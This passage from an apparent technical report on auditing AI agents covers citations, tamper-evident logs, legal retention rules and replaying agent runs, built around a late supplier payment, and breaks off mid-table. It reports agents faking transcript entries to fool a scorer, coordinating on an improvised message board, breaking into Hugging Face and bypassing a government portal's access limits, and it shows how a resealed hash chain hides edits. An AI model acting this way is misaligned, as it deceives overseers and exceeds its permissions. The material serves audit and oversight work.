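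The supplier profile could fail in the same way. If the agent writes "the supplier's term is 60 days" and cites the email, the citation is accurate, but the profile leaves out the conflicting term in the contract. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. The supplier's email passes the first two tests but fails the third, because a company shouldn't change a payment date based on an email that contradicts the contract.

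The opposite fault is a claim that has a source but no citation. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated. Some claims in the answers matched pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Readers of the answer can't see this evidence, but it is recoverable if the platform logs its search results.

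### Pages and traces that disappear

A good citation can stop working when the page it points to goes offline. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from an earlier generation than the systems above. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. The researchers searched for saved copies of these pages in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They took a saved copy as evidence that the page had existed and later gone offline. They classified addresses without one as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all the addresses. A real page that nobody archived would also be counted as invented.

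If a cited page has gone missing, readers can sometimes find the evidence in a web archive, which they can't do if the address was invented. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had an archived copy, compared with none of those from four of OpenAI's simpler search models.

Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool that tests whether links open while they write. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. But when a model replaces a dead link, the claim may not have come from the new page. The tool also can't detect changes made to a page since the agent read it, because the link still opens. To guard against this, the software has to save a dated copy of the page when the agent reads it.

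A claim can lose its evidence when traces are deleted on a schedule. Suppose the company deletes traces after 30 days but keeps the agent's memory indefinitely. The agent extracts "60 days" from an email on the first day and pays on day 60. By then, the trace of the extraction had been deleted a month earlier, along with the link to the email if the software recorded it only there. A retention period that starts when the agent writes a memory can therefore end before the memory causes any harm. Starting the period when the memory was last used would be safer, subject to any legal limit.

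### Claims that never had a stored source

A model can also write a claim from what it learned in training. The agent might add to the supplier profile that firms in this trade usually allow 60 days, although no item in its memory mentions the trade. The system never stored any evidence for this claim, so there was none to delete. Finding the training documents that led the model to make the claim is a separate and much harder task.

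Such a claim can still look sourced. If the system records parents for each item, the sentence about the trade inherits the profile's parent, and a reader who follows the recorded links back reaches real documents that don't mention the trade.

How often a chatbot searches for sources depends heavily on the model. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. In answers that used search, the claims that probably came from the model's weights were often inaccurate, but they appeared beside well-sourced claims in the same confident prose.

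### What is still possible

Suppose the email is gone and the agent's memory contains only "60 days". Someone can still check the claim against the contract, which gives 30 days, so the claim is false. But the contract can't show where "60 days" came from. The supplier may have made a mistake, the agent may have misread a correct email, or someone may have planted the figure. Who should pay the late fee depends on which of these happened.

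The same limit applies when a claim turns out to be true. If the parties had agreed on 60 days, a check would confirm the term but not show that the agent had a good reason to believe it at the time. Some claims can't be checked against a record. If the memory reads "Alice agreed by phone" and nobody recorded the call, the company can ask Alice, but her answer is new evidence that relies on her recollection.

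Verifying a claim again should therefore produce a new item, with the new source as its parent and its own date. Adding the contract as a parent of the old item would falsely record that the old item came from it. Onweller and colleagues mention methods that add citations after a model has written its text. These methods can find real support for a claim, but they don't show what the model used. The new source must also be independent of the old claim, since a second copy of the same email would confirm nothing.

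Checking records is more useful when it's done early. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents that answered questions from a store of records, wrote their answers back to it and never deleted anything. Some stores filled up with false records and others recovered. With a fixed budget of verified records, when they were added mattered more than what share of the store they made up, and the first few steps usually determined which way a run went. The stores were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products.

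If nobody can check a claim, the software can mark it as unsourced. Chen and colleagues found that marking the provenance of records changed the outcome only when the marks correlated with truth. An "unsourced" label should therefore help if unsourced claims in the store are wrong more often than the rest. In the supplier example, the label would have been misleading because the false term had a source. A label has more effect when the software enforces it, for instance by blocking an unsourced claim from setting a payment date until a person approves it.

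The company can also discard the whole store, which needs no lineage graph because every claim is removed along with everything derived from it. Ding and colleagues note that an agent that resets after each task is easier to judge, because its designer only has to consider the current prompt and tool calls. But the company would lose correct and useful memories, and the late payment would still have happened. The agent would start with nothing unless the original documents survive, in which case it can read them again and build a new store with links.

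### Claims that need no stored evidence

Many claims don't justify this effort. If an agent remembers that a manager prefers short emails, a mistake leads to one complaint, and the manager can correct it on the spot. Zhu and colleagues write that most questions to an agent's memory don't need the original text, and their router answered 61% of the LoCoMo questions from summaries alone. In Amani and colleagues' test, all four models scored higher for factual accuracy on the prompts they chose to answer without searching than on those they searched for. Those prompts may have been easier, but stored evidence matters least for easy prompts anyway.

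The stakes depend on how someone later uses a claim, and that use is unknown when the agent writes it. "60 days" is harmless in a profile that a colleague glances at before a meeting, but it costs money once it sets the date of a payment. The company can partly address this by sorting claims by the actions they could affect. It could keep the evidence for any claim that can set the amount, date or recipient of a payment, and store the preference for short emails without evidence. The peanut allergy would be harder to sort, because someone setting up the rules could easily file it under food preferences.

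## Audit by someone who did not keep the record

If the supplier disputes the late fee, an auditor from outside the company may have to work out what the agent did. The auditor did not see the agent pay, and almost everything they can read comes from the company, which has money at stake in the answer.

### What an auditor asks about one payment

The auditor needs to know who authorised the payment, what the prompt contained, which tool the agent called with which arguments, and which versions and rules applied at the time. Suppose the invoice was for €800 and the company kept full records. The answers for a1 might look like this:

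| Question | Answer for a1 | Best place to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Nobody approved this payment. The finance director had allowed the agent to pay invoices under €1,000 without asking. | The authorisation server and the director's signed instruction |
| What did the prompt contain? | The supplier profile (m2) and the fact "60 days" (m3), but not the contract | The stored prompt |
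| What did the agent do? | It called the payment tool on day 60 with the supplier's account number and €800. | The tool's own log and the bank statement |
| Which versions and rules applied? | The model, the prompt template and the payment rules, as they stood that day | The history of configuration changes |

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a separate policy layer should make and record the authorisation decision, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. The record should also show the permissions in force when the agent acted. If the director had lowered the limit to €500 a week earlier, an auditor who saw only the permissions granted at launch would wrongly clear the payment. The article also warns about shared accounts. If three agents pay through one login, the bank statement can't show which of them sent the €800.

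Human oversight is harder to document than a tool call. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises companies for using an organisational chart as proof that somebody was in charge. It asks for a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the event that triggers their intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which logs miss if they hold only inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, versions and errors. For example, a log could show that a colleague clicked "approve" on a payment without showing whether the contract was on their screen.

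### A chain of three entries

The company could have edited any of these records. A hash chain makes editing harder to hide, because each entry includes a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Real systems compute the fingerprints with functions such as SHA-256. A toy function shows the same mechanism with sums that a reader can check. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 1, and the log has three entries, the first two written weeks before the payment:

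```
entry 1  email read, 60 days       7 ×  1 +  60 =  67   remainder 67
entry 2  contract read, 30 days    7 × 67 +  30 = 499   remainder 14
entry 3  payment sent, 800 euros   7 × 14 + 800 = 898   remainder 25
```

To check the log, the auditor repeats the sums and compares the results with the stored fingerprints 67, 14 and 25.

The company has a reason to change entry 2, because it shows that the agent had read the correct term long before it paid late. If somebody changes the 30 to 60, the sum for entry 2 becomes 44, and the auditor notices that it doesn't match the stored fingerprint of 14. Replacing the 14 with 44 only moves the mismatch to entry 3, where the sum is now 41 but the stored fingerprint is 25.

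But the company can replace that fingerprint too. It can also delete entry 2 and compute a new fingerprint for the payment, 7 × 67 + 800 = 1,269, which leaves a remainder of 8. Either way, the altered log passes the auditor's check.

The remedy is to have an outside witness record the state of the log. Suppose an independent party noted soon after the payment that the log had three entries and that the latest fingerprint was 25.

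| What the company presents | Fingerprints in the log | Do the sums work? | Does it match the witness (3 entries, latest 25)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original log | 67, 14, 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Entry 2 changed, fingerprints left alone | 67, 14, 25 | No | Yes |
| Entry 2 changed, chain resealed | 67, 44, 41 | Yes | No |
| Entry 2 deleted, chain resealed | 67, 8 | Yes | No |

The auditor has to make both checks, since each catches something the other misses. The count also matters once the log has grown. If the log now has fifty entries, the auditor recomputes the first three and compares the result with 25.

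A chain of plain hashes held by the company itself does not prove that nobody altered a record after writing it, because anyone who can reseal the chain after deleting a record can also reseal it after altering one. Help Net Security writes that a chain held by the company proves at least this much, which is too generous for plain hashes. Without a witness, such a chain mainly protects against accidents and against people who can edit only part of the file.

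If the witness records the numbers once a day, the company has up to a day to rewrite new entries before anyone outside has a fingerprint of them. The audit also depends on a strong hash function. In the toy version, an entry of 127 gives the same fingerprint as an entry of 30, so a forger could swap them. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

### Who else can hold the evidence

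This problem arose in hospitals before companies had agents. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (Fairweather, Wittner and colleagues, 2020) considers software that recommends treatments. The software's owner normally wants good records because they show that it follows clinical standards, but after a recommendation harms a patient, the owner has a motive to falsify or destroy them. The paper's policy therefore forbids the owner from being the only keeper of the evidence, requires a trusted third party to supply the timestamps, and lets the patient check the evidence and store a copy for a future claim.

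The supplier could have the same protection if the company sent it a signed receipt with each payment, stating the term the agent had applied. But Fairweather and colleagues point out that a signature shows only that some machine used the private key, which malware may have stolen. They require special hardware to protect the key and give its owner a fixed period to report a theft.

A receipt or a fingerprint doesn't show that the company still has the email, because the company could delete the text and keep only its hash. MacMillan and Krishnan (2026), in *Proof-of-Retention*, propose a test for this, designed for organisations that share database tables. When the data changes hands, a trusted broker combines it with several random numbers, hashes each combination and stores the results. Months later, an auditor reveals one of the random numbers and asks for the matching hash. The party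 can compute it only if it kept the data, since an ordinary hash isn't enough, and the auditor never sees the data. Each random number can be used only once, because the party could save the answer and reuse it. The system was designed but not built or tested in experiments. If the company passed this test for the supplier's email, that would show the text still exists.

Few agent systems seem to protect their traces against undetected tampering. In their survey of June 2026, Wang and colleagues grade traces as merely logged, tamper-evident, or attested, which usually means backed by a signed statement about the system that produced them. None of the published descriptions of observability and provenance systems they compared mentions tamper-evidence, signing or attestation, though some systems may have protection that their makers didn't describe. The survey also covered only a selection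 of works, and several of those on observability had not yet been peer reviewed.

### Unaltered, complete and true

A witness can't detect an event that the software never logged, because the chain has no gap and the count of entries is correct. Comparing the log with the bank statement would expose an unlogged payment, but not an unlogged decision that left no record outside the company.

A log can also be complete and unaltered but still misleading. Entry 1 accurately records an email that was wrong. An entry can also misdescribe the event itself. If an agent writes its own log and reports a phone call to Alice that it never made, the hash chain protects that false report from alteration like any other entry. Having the surrounding software write the log reduces this risk, but in July 2026 some agents found a way to deceive the software.

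### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In that month, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Each company began with half of the record. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own systems. It ran analysis agents over its log of the attack and, as SecurityBrief UK reports, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. It also had some of the agent's own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it retrieved them from an outside machine that the agent used as a base.

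OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but didn't know what the agents had done to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Neither company could answer the first question in the auditor's table, who was responsible, until they compared what they knew.

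Earlier records had not led anyone to end the tests. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents in the same cybersecurity evaluation, which were using a software package store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, after the store had crashed. OpenAI took the store offline and resumed testing two days later, before the break-in. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

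METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside audit of the case. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from a copy of the message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. From these they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

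To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. Based on this test, they believe that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Many transcripts had small gaps or stopped early, so the set captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. The test covers only the main board. Agents also passed information through other services, which METR thinks carried a small share of the total.

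The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not recover all the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls that OpenAI did retrieve. A timestamp on each log entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

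Some transcript entries were false when they were written. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to fake them, and some managed to run a different command from the one shown. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contain such faked calls. All those it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though it notes that a sufficiently successful fake might leave no sign in the transcript. A hash chain over these transcripts would not have exposed the fakes, because nobody changed the entries after they were written.

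The investigators could not rule out later changes either. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running the service that held it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks they are unlikely to have materially changed the evidence, because it saw some attempts but no successful ones, and the agents had little reason to do so. If an outside party had stored fingerprints of the board before 19 July, the investigators could have checked for such changes.

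METR depended on OpenAI in several ways. OpenAI selected the transcripts by keyword search and attested that it had not redacted them. It first supplied about 285, then a broader, overlapping set of 1,196 after METR pointed out that the selection was incomplete. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

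It needed that access because people could not read so much text in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says that Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR did not notice Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

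A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objects that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The commenter describes the terms fairly, but METR published a detailed account of the limits of its evidence, including some that reflect badly on OpenAI's records, and readers would know much less without its work.

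### A delay of 84 days

A simpler problem in the Australian Medicare portal case was late notification. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later.

These dates don't show whether the record was missing or nobody looked at it. More logging would help only if the record was missing. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the delay with an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data and staff contained the agent within an hour.

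By the time the agency heard of the access, any log that an organisation deleted after 30 days would have been gone, but one kept for six months would still have existed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, a category defined by how a system is used, to be kept for at least six months. *Article 12* requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise it in operation.

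The Act divides the duty to keep the logs between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Article 19 covers providers, and Article 26, in the text published by the European Commission, covers deployers. Both must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their control, so a company that rents an agent may hold no logs and have to ask the vendor for them. Financial institutions keep their logs under the existing rules for financial records.

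The Act specifies the minimum content of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced matches, and which people verified the results. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or witnesses for any system, so a plain file that the company can edit could meet its wording.

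These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

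An agent that pays suppliers probably falls into neither group. Even after those dates, then, the auditor of a1 would depend on the records the company had chosen to keep or had to keep under other laws, such as accounting laws.

### When a court orders everything kept

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. On 13 May 2025, in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and data that privacy law might require OpenAI to erase.

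The publishers wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and deleted chats might contain the proof. Nobody could tell in advance which ones did, so a narrow order risked losing them. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. In June 2025, the district judge rejected the objection.

The duty to keep new chats lasted about four and a half months. On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from accounts the publishers identified. This arrangement is easier to defend because it ties the data to a reason for keeping it. But it came too late for people who had deleted a private chat during the summer and reasonably expected it to disappear.

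The company in the supplier example could limit such an order more precisely. As soon as the supplier disputes the fee, the company could suspend deletion only for the payment and its ancestors in the lineage graph, and delete everything else on schedule. But under the sound rule, those ancestors include the note on Alice's leave, and a judge might have to decide whether the company must keep it.

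## Reproducing an answer or an action

An auditor with a complete log can read that the agent paid the supplier €800 on day 60. The auditor may also want to see the agent do it again, which can mean several things. In a playback, the software reruns the recorded session, taking every model output and tool response from the log. In a re-execution, the model computes its output again from the same inputs. In a repetition, the agent does the task many times to count how often it pays on day 60.

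| Method | What a successful result shows | What the company must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The recorded outputs lead to this payment when they pass through the company's software | Every model output, tool response, clock reading and random choice, in order, and the software version |
| Re-execution | This model produces this output from these inputs | The exact prompt with all retrieved content, the tool responses, the model's weights, the sampling settings and random seed, and the versions of the software and hardware that ran the model |
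| Repetition | How often the agent acts this way | The model and its settings, and a copy of the starting state (memory, open invoices, date) to restore before each run |

A playback can't show that the model would write the same outputs again, because no model runs.

### Playing back a recorded run

Most of an agent's software is ordinary code that does the same thing every time it gets the same inputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists the exceptions: model outputs, clock readings, random choices and calls to outside systems. If the software records each of these as an event, the ordinary code can run again using the recorded events.

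*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that works this way. Developers mark each point where the agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. The tool saves the input and output at each point, with details such as the model version. During playback, the third call to the model receives the third saved answer. Playback stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than it did originally, but the tool doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same.

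They tested the tool on six small incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. Twenty playbacks of each gave identical results without calling a model. Recording took 23 microseconds per marked point and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. However, simple programs with fixed outputs stood in for the models, and each incident had only three steps. The test shows that the mechanism works, but not that developers of a large agent would remember to mark every point. An unmarked call runs live during playback, so an unmarked payment tool could pay the supplier a second time.

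A playback also needs the intermediate steps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 recorded runs of a system in which agents develop trading strategies. The replay took the model's proposal from the record and reran the calculations around it. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the record held the intermediate files, sorted by stage and linked to each other. None could be replayed when the same files were unsorted, or when the record held only the final files. The auditor was a language model with a fixed number of lookups, so an auditor with more lookups might have succeeded with the unsorted files, but not with the final files alone, because they lacked the intermediate steps.

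### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

A language model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt ought to give the same answer every time.

The scores themselves can change, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4:

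```
one after another:  1000 + 4 → 1000,   + 4 → 1000,   + 4 → 1000
in two halves:      1000 + 4 → 1000,   4 + 4 = 8,    1000 + 8 → 1010
```

Rounding removes each 4 when the 4s are added one at a time. In the second line, two of them are added together first, and their sum is large enough not to be rounded away.

The order in which the numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests from different users together in batches to keep the graphics processor (GPU) busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processing units on one chip. With only one request, the software splits its sum in half so that both units have work, but with four, each unit takes whole sums and adds the numbers in sequence. One user's request can therefore change the last digits of another user's scores.

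*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes differences in results to changes in the server's load, which the user can't see. It rejects the more popular explanation, that the result depends on which unit happens to finish first, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results every time.

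The company measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

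One changed token can alter the rest of an answer because the model reads it when choosing every later token. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's answers to requests run one at a time with its answers to the same requests on a busy server. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens.

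Such a difference could decide which tool an agent calls. It could also be rare enough for a short test to miss. If an agent acted differently in 8 out of 1,000 runs, a tester who ran it 20 times would have only about a 15% chance of seeing the difference.

### The price of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do each calculation on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after one of the kernels was improved. The company had made little effort to optimise the new kernels.

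LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the method in the same month. vLLM, another serving program, has a similar mode. The method slows output for everyone on the server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, eleven requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

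Their own system generates text at full speed and then checks it in blocks of fixed size, but only for requests that need it. If the check gives a different token, the system goes back to the last token that matched. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batches instead. Their system processes each prompt alone, then fills every later batch up to the same size with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, although it wastes most of its work when few requests are active. They prove that its output doesn't depend on other users' requests. Their test used 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer, far short of the 103rd token, where the Feynman answers began to differ. But the test compared the chosen tokens' probabilities exactly, which would reveal a small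 drift before any token changed.

A "deterministic" mode doesn't guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four configurations of these modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. They varied the batch and other server choices, such as whether to read a long prompt in pieces or reuse earlier calculations. Three of the four configurations matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four showed mismatches for every kind of variation with Gemma 3 4B. Many of these differences would be too small to change a token, but nobody can assume that in advance. The researchers' own engine, which they verified with mathematical proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the standard modes.

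These guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format and the way work is divided among GPUs. A company that wants to rerun a payment decision years later must therefore keep the setup or be able to rebuild it.

### What cannot be restored

Most companies rent their model from a provider and control none of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some leading hosted models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model, however, replayed its runs exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

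A hosted model can also disappear. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 a provider retired the weights of a model called V4 Flash and sent requests for that name to its successor. Callers saw no change. An auditor therefore can't tell from a logged model name alone which model wrote an answer. Recording the identifier the server returns with each answer would help an auditor detect a switch, but it wouldn't restore access to the old model. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights.

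Two 2026 papers on the same recording tool show how hard it is to promise exact re-execution. The September paper, *NovaFabric* (2026), describes an "exact" mode that runs the agent again with the same weights, software, data and environment. The output is identical only if the original run was deterministic. In the October paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), the "exact" mode only reports whether the record has a fixed environment and a random seed for every call, without running anything.

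The outside world is harder to restore than the model. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and the agent's own actions change what it will find next time. For example, after an agent pays a company's invoice, the accounting system lists the invoice as paid. To test the decision again, the company needs a copy of the accounting system from before the payment and a fake payment tool.

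Even a simulated world is difficult to rebuild. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code without a model. They counted a replay as successful if the printed output, database changes and benchmark verdict all matched the original run. With the original runs' declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays succeeded. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 succeeded.

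Most of the differences were trivial. In 25 of the 29 failed replays, the first mismatch was the printed expiry of a login token, and at least 24 of these reached the same final database and verdict. In the other four, the output and verdict matched but the database did not.

In one run, the copies rebuilt by both methods passed every check but still differed. When the researchers sent each copy the same request for a password reset code, the visible responses matched, but the copies stored different data because their random number generators were in different states. A copy can therefore match the original in everything the tester compares and still behave differently at the next step.

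### Agents beside ordinary programs

In scientific work, an agent's decision often depends on large calculations run outside any language model. Many agent frameworks log prompts and responses separately from these calculations. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's provenance model to put the prompts, responses and calculations in one graph.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. As the printer builds an object, sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the results of different settings for the next layers, and another program scores them. An agent then asks GPT-4o to choose. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect thousands of later layers.

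PROV-AGENT records each use of a tool by the agent as an activity, just like a run of the physics model. It also records every call to the AI model, with links to the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and temperature. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, a scientist can find the prompt behind it, then follow the links back to the scores and sensor readings, or forward to the layers it affected. The record can also include which machine and GPU ran a task, which matters when re-running it because different hardware may round numbers differently.

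The researchers built this into Flowcept, an existing open-source system for recording workflows. A developer adds one line above each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper. The first version stored only the agent's ID and name, although the data model can also hold the versions of models and tools. The team ran example queries on a mock version of the printing workflow because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished. They did not test whether anyone could replay a print from the record. A replay could probably rerun the physics model from its stored inputs, but it would have to take GPT-4o's choices from the log.

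### Replaying the late payment

Suppose the agent checked for due invoices on day 60, looked up the supplier's invoice and paid it. To replay a1, the company needs a record of each step:

| Step | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| The software reads the date | Day 60 |
| It searches the agent's memory | The text of the profile (m2) and the fact "60 days" (m3) as they stood that day, in the order they appeared in the prompt |
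| The model asks to see the invoice | The full prompt, with instructions and tool descriptions; the model's identifier and settings; the output |
| The accounting system responds | €800, unpaid |
| The model decides to pay | The new prompt, which now includes the invoice, and the output |
| The software checks the payment limit | The software version and the €1,000 limit in force |
| The payment tool responds | The amount and account number sent, and the bank's confirmation |

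The contract, the email and the note on Alice's leave are not in the table. They are ancestors of the payment, but the model read only what the agent had written from them. The company would need them to replay the writing of m1 and m3.

Now suppose the company logged only the request, "Pay any supplier invoices that are due", and the answer, "I have paid the supplier €800." A playback stops at the first step because the log has no date. If the software uses live systems instead, it reads today's date and searches today's memory, where a colleague may already have corrected the payment term to 30 days. The accounting system then shows the invoice as paid, and the agent reports that nothing is due. This run doesn't reproduce the late payment, although the model may be unchanged, and repeating it would only measure more precisely how the agent behaves under today's conditions.

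Logging the full prompt of the final model call would be much better. The company could then send the same text to the same model, if the model still exists, and see whether it again outputs a decision to pay. But the log would still lack the bank's response and the earlier steps.

### When playback is enough

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that tracing a result doesn't require the model to repeat itself. In software development, for instance, it's enough to keep the requirements, the state of the code, the changes, the tool calls and the test results, all linked to the version that the team accepted. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that an operator should be able to reproduce a single request regardless of what else the server was doing at the time.

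Playback is enough for the dispute over the late fee, because the company paid on day 60 and owes the fee whether or not the model would do the same again. Playback also suits a developer who has changed the code around the model and wants to check whether the new code still handles old cases correctly.

Reproducing a recorded result is weaker evidence about cases outside the record. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checked 144 archived records of software for approving actions, without rerunning the original programs. A later review found an invalid request, outside the archived cases, that both the approval program and the reference program used to check it had wrongly accepted. The two programs' agreement on the archived cases had not revealed this shared fault.

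Exact re-execution is needed when somebody doubts that the model wrote the logged output, because playing back the log reproduces a forged output as faithfully as a real one. With the weights and a deterministic setup, an auditor could run the logged prompt and compare the result letter by letter. For a hosted model, probably only the provider could do this. Engineers also need exact re-execution to find faults in the serving software. Gond and colleagues note that some of these faults appear only with particular batches.

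Neither method shows whether the late payment was typical. Running a deterministic model 1,000 times on the same input gives only one observation, and a small change to the prompt might produce a different answer. To learn how often the agent pays late, the company has to vary the random seed, the wording of the request or the order of the memories, and restore the starting state before each run. Recorded tool responses may not be enough. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may make a tool call it didn't make the first time, so the test needs a rule for calls that have no recorded response. For example, if the agent tries to open the contract and the test returns an error, the agent could look more likely to pay late than it is.

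## Finding the cause of a failure

Even if the agent pays the supplier on day 60 in every repetition, the company doesn't know why. The lineage graph narrows the possible causes to the three sources and three memory items behind the payment, but it doesn't show which one led to the late fee and which were only in a prompt along the way.

A cause is something whose removal or change would have altered the outcome. The company can test a suspected cause with a counterfactual replay, in which it changes that factor, runs the agent again and compares the results.

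### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the company restores the agent's memory and the accounting system to their original state before each test, and gets these results:

| Change | The agent pays on |
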